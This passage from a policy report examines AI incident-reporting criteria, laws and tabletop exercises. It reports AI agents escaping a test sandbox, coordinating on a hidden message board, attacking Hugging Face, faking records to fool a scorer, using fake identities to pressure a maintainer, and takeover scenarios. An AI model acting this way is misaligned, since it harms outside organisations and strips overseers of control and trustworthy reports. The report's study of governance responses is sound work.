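The criteria work well for the espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the attackers using its model, so AI was clearly a cause, and no exclusion applied. The campaign met the third criterion, which led straight to "escalate" without anyone having to measure the damage first. Why it met that criterion is less clear, since none of the three conditions obviously describes spies misusing a working model. The assessors may have counted the misuse as a loss of control by the developer.

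The harm to ChatGPT users is much harder to classify. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There were also reports of hospital stays and deaths. The first criterion is hard to apply because nobody can tell from one conversation whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot. The third did not apply. Gomez and colleagues therefore used the fourth criterion to treat all the conversations as one incident, judged the combined harm severe, and escalated the incident.

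However, they report that the harm reached only level 3 in every category under the scale's numerical definitions. The scale has no good measure of distress or emotional dependence, and no way to add up harm across categories. Their judgement therefore seems to have decided the result, and another assessor who followed the scale literally could have stopped at "alert".

### Why rules miss incidents

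Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current rules. One is that both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 usually require confirmed harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but cannot see what the thief does next, so it may never learn that the event has met the legal definition. Only California's clause on models that deceive their developers clearly applies without harm. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly addresses this problem for stolen weights.

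Rules also tend to judge incidents one at a time. Grok users made about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together would score 4 or 5. EU financial firms already have to assess computer failures together if they share a root cause, and the fourth criterion copies this rule. The criterion works only if somebody can see all the incidents, and one AI company can't see another's data. Even pooled company data would not have exposed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors pieced together.

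Other definitions contain thresholds that are impractical to test. The AI Act counts some violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents. To apply this, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. California's numerical threshold for a catastrophic risk is easier to apply, but it is so high that a security breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people would fall well below it.

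Finally, reporting rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, but chatbots cause harm continuously and in many countries at once. If any such harm sets off a trigger, the trigger will always be active and officials will ignore it, but without one they may never look at the problem.

### Watching for a change in the rate

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies could report how often a harm occurs, and officials would respond to a spike or a sustained rise.

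Suppose regulators accepted 0.07 percent as the normal rate for ChatGPT and set the trigger to fire if the rate reached 0.09 percent for four weeks in a row. With 700 million weekly users, the number of people showing risk factors would have to rise from 490,000 to 630,000 and stay there for four weeks. But if ChatGPT grew to 900 million weekly users and the rate stayed at 0.07 percent, the number would also reach 630,000, yet the trigger would not fire. Regulators would have to decide whether they care more about the risk to each user or the total harm, and they might need a threshold for both.

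The data for this do not exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one-off studies, but they measured different things. Anthropic looked for conversations that could disempower users. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues want companies to first agree on categories, then measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. They expect reliable baselines to require sustained data collection and probably pooled data from several developers. A government could start sooner by following the trend at one company, as long as the company told it whenever the measurement method changed.

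Using a baseline also means treating existing harm as normal. If the rate of harm rises slowly and regulators keep updating the baseline, the rate may never exceed the tolerance. The formula for bank capital has the same weakness during a long lending boom. Regulators could address this by fixing the baseline for several years and also setting an absolute limit.

### How much the test can show

The test shows more about how the criteria work than about how accurate they are. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different risks, and people had already noticed all of them. They included no random sample of minor incidents, so they could not measure false alarms. They also did not have independent experts decide which incidents deserved escalation, whereas Edelstein and colleagues did when they tested the health regulations.

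The framework's designers tested it on incidents themselves as part of the design process, so the criteria may suit these ten cases better than new ones. They acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgements, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. They also varied the facts of each incident, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

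The incidents of July 2026 are a useful addition because nobody designed the criteria with them in mind. The facts below come from the organisations involved and press reports. The author applied the eight criteria and the legal rules to those facts, except where a named source made the judgement.

During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that around 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The timeline is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

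| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents | On-call staff find the message board and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software service | Incident responders know, but their leaders don't grasp the significance of the message board |
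| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in that software | The software's maker |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI's report mentions no new alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder but can't identify it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI compares stolen credentials with Hugging Face | Both companies realise that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
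| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

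Agents were first seen on the internet 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but outsiders have not checked its account of who knew what. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The terms of their work excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes.

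The incident should have reached "escalate" under the third of the eight criteria, loss of control by the developer. An assessor with OpenAI's information could have reached that result on 26 May and would have had little reason to doubt it by 5 July. An assessor with only Hugging Face's information would probably have chosen "alert", because the company knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not that a developer had lost control. The two companies connected what they knew only when they compared credentials, a week after the attack had ended.

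A trigger this sensitive would also fire often. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each case had led to an international response, other governments would soon have stopped paying attention to them. Graduated triggers would suit such frequent incidents better. An escape from a test could require a confidential report to a national agency, while an attack on an outside organisation, or agents gaining administrator control, could require escalation.

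### Which laws applied

The break-in did not trigger California's reporting rule. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). Nobody had died or been injured, no model weights had been stolen, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the clause's exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Its agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful fakes in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and the law also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.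 Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the clause applies, so the threshold is hard to test.

It is also unclear whether the EU's reporting rule applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report covers models on the market, while the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack, with its safeguards reduced. If that made the incident a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, OpenAI had until about 25 July to report it, though the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August.

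The US government's October guidance would have handled the case best. An agent going online without permission is a significant uninstructed action, so the events of 26 May would count as a "control incident" even though nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed. But the guidance is voluntary and appeared three months after the attack.

OpenAI has since written its own trigger. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule they would need a reason to continue a test, whereas on 27 June they looked for a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate in hindsight, and an outside tester should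 check it with a surprise drill.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The institute had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Across 122 runs of the test, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

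The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It then informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and others affected. It had published an account by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on it.

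The institute responded much faster than OpenAI did, partly because the people who saw the alert also had the authority to stop the test. Its detection was weaker, since it had no system for watching the test as it ran, and general network monitoring raised the alarm three days after the first action. Until then, the maintainer could see suspicious code but could not easily tell that it came from a government laboratory.

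No AI law clearly applied. The duties in California and the EU apply to developers, not outside testers, and there was no confirmed harm. California's deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer, but this agent deceived strangers. Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents.

The case is probably an "alert" under the eight criteria. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and could still stop them, so it would be hard to call this a loss of control. But it was a near miss that exposed a weakness in how other organisations test models.

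The fourth criterion might change that result. Many of the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks. In some of the institute's runs, a mistake in the instructions also made success within the rules appear impossible. Both organisations had switched off safeguards against hacking. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). An official who grouped these cases would have seen the same problem at two developers and a government laboratory, which is a strong reason for countries to coordinate. The shared cause does not explain every case, because some of the institute's agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

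The institute's agents began attacking real targets four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own incident. A useful checklist entry could therefore require every laboratory that tests hacking skills to suspend similar tests after such a disclosure, until someone has checked the agents' internet access, instructions and monitoring. The institute admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

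### What governments did next

California's emergency office had no report to act on, so the state turned to older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

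Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. A lawsuit can discourage carelessness, but even a successful one is far too slow to contain an incident.

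Other authorities have mostly asked for information. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Members of Congress demanded records but got little, according to Mission Local. The EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office as its enforcement powers began. OpenAI filed an EU report on a related incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. But the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the EU's trigger worked on time.

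Several of the people involved now want a stronger law in California. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, believes that his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weak test environment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

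In this case, the trigger matters more than the length of the deadline. Suppose California had required a report within 72 hours whenever a developer learned that its agents had broken into another organisation. OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report, two days after it told the public. If the trigger had been agents reaching the internet without permission, the report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the attack. California would then also receive reports of many harmless escapes, but one office could manage to read 80 confidential reports.

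## What officials did in simulated AI crises

With a better reporting rule, California might have learned about OpenAI's escaped agents in May 2026, but someone would still have had to decide how to respond. The closest evidence on how officials would make such decisions comes from tabletop exercises. In the most relevant ones, senior European officials spent time debating whether they had a national crisis when they could have been responding to it.

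### Three cabinets and a model called FlowGPT

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

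In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards. Officials could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that did not stop criminals from using the other model.

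The officials had no agreed threshold for when frequent cyberattacks become a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of which hospitals, power companies and government systems were most exposed, so they could not work out what to protect first. A government could prepare for both problems without knowing which AI model will cause the crisis. The US already has a severity scale for cyberattacks, which settles part of the threshold question.

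The officials also depended on the developer to tell them how dangerous its model was, although the developer had reasons to play down the risk. If they acted against the developer, they would have to admit that the government had backed the wrong project and accept the economic cost. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. That leverage is strongest before the government pays, so the original contract should require the developer to share test results in an emergency.

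International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis. The officials discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help more victims defend themselves, but it could show attackers what the defenders knew.

### A cyberattack with no known attacker

RAND's American researchers ran a more extreme scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the president's most senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

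The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted other parts of the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had launched the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

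During the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A checklist could put these steps first and delay any action against a suspected country until officials have better evidence.

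In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran those systems, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a command sent over a network might not work on a compromised system. Two groups discussed the risks such switches would pose to security and civil rights.

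Every group wanted to strike back once it knew that the attacker was an AI agent. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network too. A checklist that consists mainly of phone numbers would fail in that case, so officials also need printed copies and a separate way to communicate.

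Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom played in the same run. The results are therefore better evidence of the problems that well-informed people notice than of what a government would do.

### Exercises that led to a playbook

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used its exercises to write a document. In June 2024 it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an attack on a system that used AI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said such an attack needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

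CISA then drafted the playbook and tested it in another exercise, this time with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The final version, published in January 2025, explains how companies can share information about incidents and what CISA may do with that information. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

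Testing a draft before publication is good practice, and few other plans for AI emergencies have been tested even that much. But the playbook covers voluntary cooperation and doesn't tell officials when they must act. CISA's description of the exercises gives their aims but no measure of performance, so outsiders can't tell whether the draft helped anyone respond faster.

### Canada's scenarios to 2030

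A Canadian workshop looked further ahead. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, brought about 30 people to Ottawa. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They discussed five possible futures, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*:

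- AI stops improving, but people use it much more widely.
- AI comes close to human ability in most areas, and society becomes dependent on it.
- Rival companies or countries control superintelligent systems.
- One company or country controls the only such system.
- A superintelligent system escapes human control.

The workshop shows what participants thought governments should prepare, not how they would behave under pressure, because it had no turns and no simulated orders to give. Their priorities included international monitoring of AI abilities "with concrete metrics and response triggers", although the published summary gives no values for either. They also wanted incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and emergency plans.

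The group that discussed an escaped superintelligence expected events to move faster than leaders could make decisions. It considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but accepted that this would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. A government that waited until the crisis to decide might have no tolerable option, so the participants mainly emphasized preventing an escape. Some also suggested backup systems that don't rely on computers, which would be useful in many other disasters.

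### Exercises since the summer of 2026

Governments have continued to run exercises, mostly on cyberattacks. In July 2026, members of the US Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The attackers used AI, but the scenario identified them, so the lawmakers did not have to work out who was responsible, which was the hardest question in Robot Insurgency.

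After G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok in October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the group would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had not set a date. Sellers' *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026) reports that the exercises will cover attacks on banks.

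Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers have been simulating how the public and Washington might turn against them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. These exercises may help the companies protect themselves, but they don't test whether a developer would give a government what it needs in the first hours of a crisis. A joint exercise between developers and governments could test that, and would also show officials whom to call.

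### Where the exercises agree

The table compares how participants handled four questions that a checklist would have to address.

| Question | RAND Europe | Robot Insurgency | Canadian workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Known from the start to be criminals | Unknown at first, and central to every response | Varied by scenario |
| Can the government control private computing? | Some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, little over the downloadable model | Players wanted targeted shutdowns but doubted they were possible | Some participants proposed "kill switches" for AI agents |
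| Should it talk to rivals? | Officials debated whether to share intelligence with them | All four groups wanted a private channel to China | Participants wanted rival powers to share information |
| What should it tell the public? | Specific advice for the most exposed organisations was the most useful | Two groups wanted a plan but disagreed about what to ask of civilians | Not a main topic |

The need for contact with rivals is the most consistent finding, and a private channel costs little. The channel has to exist before the crisis, because suspicion can make it harder to set up once the crisis starts. When one Canadian group imagined that only China had superintelligence, the group identified no benefits, and some participants thought this scenario would mean the end of the world. Officials who think this way might refuse to make a call that would help both countries.

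The participants had the right aim on private computing but lacked the means to achieve it. A checklist entry for ministers to shut down infected machines is useless unless someone has already listed the machines, found the legal power and agreed a procedure with the owners. Europe's officials had the same difficulty with a model that thousands of people might have copied, since no single company could withdraw it. In that case, a checklist should concentrate on protecting likely targets.

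Robot Insurgency players disagreed more sharply about public messages. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would also wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The European finding suggests starting more modestly, with separate draft messages telling hospitals, banks and power companies exactly what to disconnect or repair.

Coordination was also difficult within governments. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which participants in Poland struggled to coordinate across time zones with those who joined from their home countries. One observer said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". A checklist entry with a four-hour deadline therefore needs an owner who can act while colleagues abroad are asleep.

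### What an exercise cannot show

Some findings follow directly from the organisers' choices about the scenario. RAND Europe's scenario gave the government no reliable way to assess FlowGPT independently, so the officials had to rely on its developer. That dependence is realistic, but it was built into the scenario. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the scenario, tests AI models and could benefit from the conclusion that governments need independent testing. The debate over thresholds is more informative, because the officials could have chosen to act without resolving it.

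The scenario also affects what players ask for. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted shutdown switches and ways to trace attacks. In a biological scenario from the same RAND series, players proposed disease surveillance and better early warning (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). These requests don't establish which threat governments should fund.

Players also face no real consequences. They can halt a national champion without losing an election, being sued or putting thousands of people out of work, which could make them bolder than real ministers. But they may also be slower, because a real cabinet has lawyers and technical staff to prepare its options, while Robot Insurgency's players first met the problem in a two-hour session.

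Participants' requests for thresholds don't prove that thresholds would help. RAND designed the American exercises to find out which capabilities and playbooks players wanted, and players can easily ask for things that somebody else will pay for. None of the exercises had a comparison group with agreed thresholds. Even with thresholds, the European officials might have argued just as long over whether the attacks had crossed one.

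Some of that argument may be useful. If the Robot Insurgency players had been working under a rule that treated any deadly attack on infrastructure as an act of war by the most likely state, they would have decided faster, but they might have confronted China over something it didn't do. A trigger should shorten the debate about whether to take safe first steps and leave officials free to keep debating who is responsible.

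Finally, finding a gap doesn't fix it, as Britain showed when it left most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus unimplemented before Covid-19.

### A test with and without a checklist

Smith and colleagues plan to run their scenario again, and may give players new capabilities or ready-made playbooks to criticise. The criticism would improve the playbooks, but it would be weak evidence that they change what players do. A stronger test would have the same teams play both with and without playbooks, as the operating-room simulation trial did with checklists.

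Each team of officials would play two scenarios of similar difficulty, such as a stolen model and a model that copies itself to rented computers. The organisers would draw lots to decide which scenario came first and which one the team played with a checklist. Teams that used the checklist first might remember it in the second scenario, so the researchers should also compare results from the first round alone.

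Every team would need the same laws, contact details and background papers. If only the checklist teams received them, the test would show that information helps, but not whether the checklist does. The teams without a checklist should get the same material in an ordinary folder, much as they would find it at work.

Observers could score four things:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Time to decision | Minutes from the arrival of the key evidence to an order with a named owner |
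| Steps missed | Share of necessary steps that the team never took |
| Needless action | Harmful orders in a scenario that turns out to be a false alarm |
| Fixation | Minutes spent following an entry that doesn't fit the emergency |

Lawyers and technical experts who have not seen the checklist should write the list of necessary steps. Otherwise the checklist teams would score well because they had the answers. The list should include only steps that most experts accept, such as preserving records, contacting the developer and finding the right legal power. Experts do not agree on whether to switch off a model that hospitals depend on, so observers should record the team's choice and reasons without marking it right or wrong.

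The last two measures need extra scenarios. In one, the report of an escaped model would be mistaken. In another, the evidence would first suggest a hacker and later the model itself, so a team following the hacking entry would have to change its response. A checklist would not be worth using if it saved 20 minutes but doubled the number of needless shutdowns.

The test would need more teams than any of these exercises had. Suppose a checklist saves 20 minutes on average, and the saving varies between teams with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The number of teams needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly:

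teams = (2.8 × 30 / 20)² ≈ 18

Eighteen teams of six would require 108 officials, about twice as many as took part in RAND Europe's three exercises. Detecting a saving of only 10 minutes would take about 71 teams. But two-hour sessions are short enough to repeat, and 18 teams could finish both main scenarios in a total of 72 hours of play.

Most of the players should be the duty officers and deputies who would handle the first hours of a real emergency, since 18 cabinets are not available. One opportunity is the G7's planned exercises, where three teams from each of the seven finance ministries would make 21, enough to test a short checklist for an AI-enabled attack on banks.
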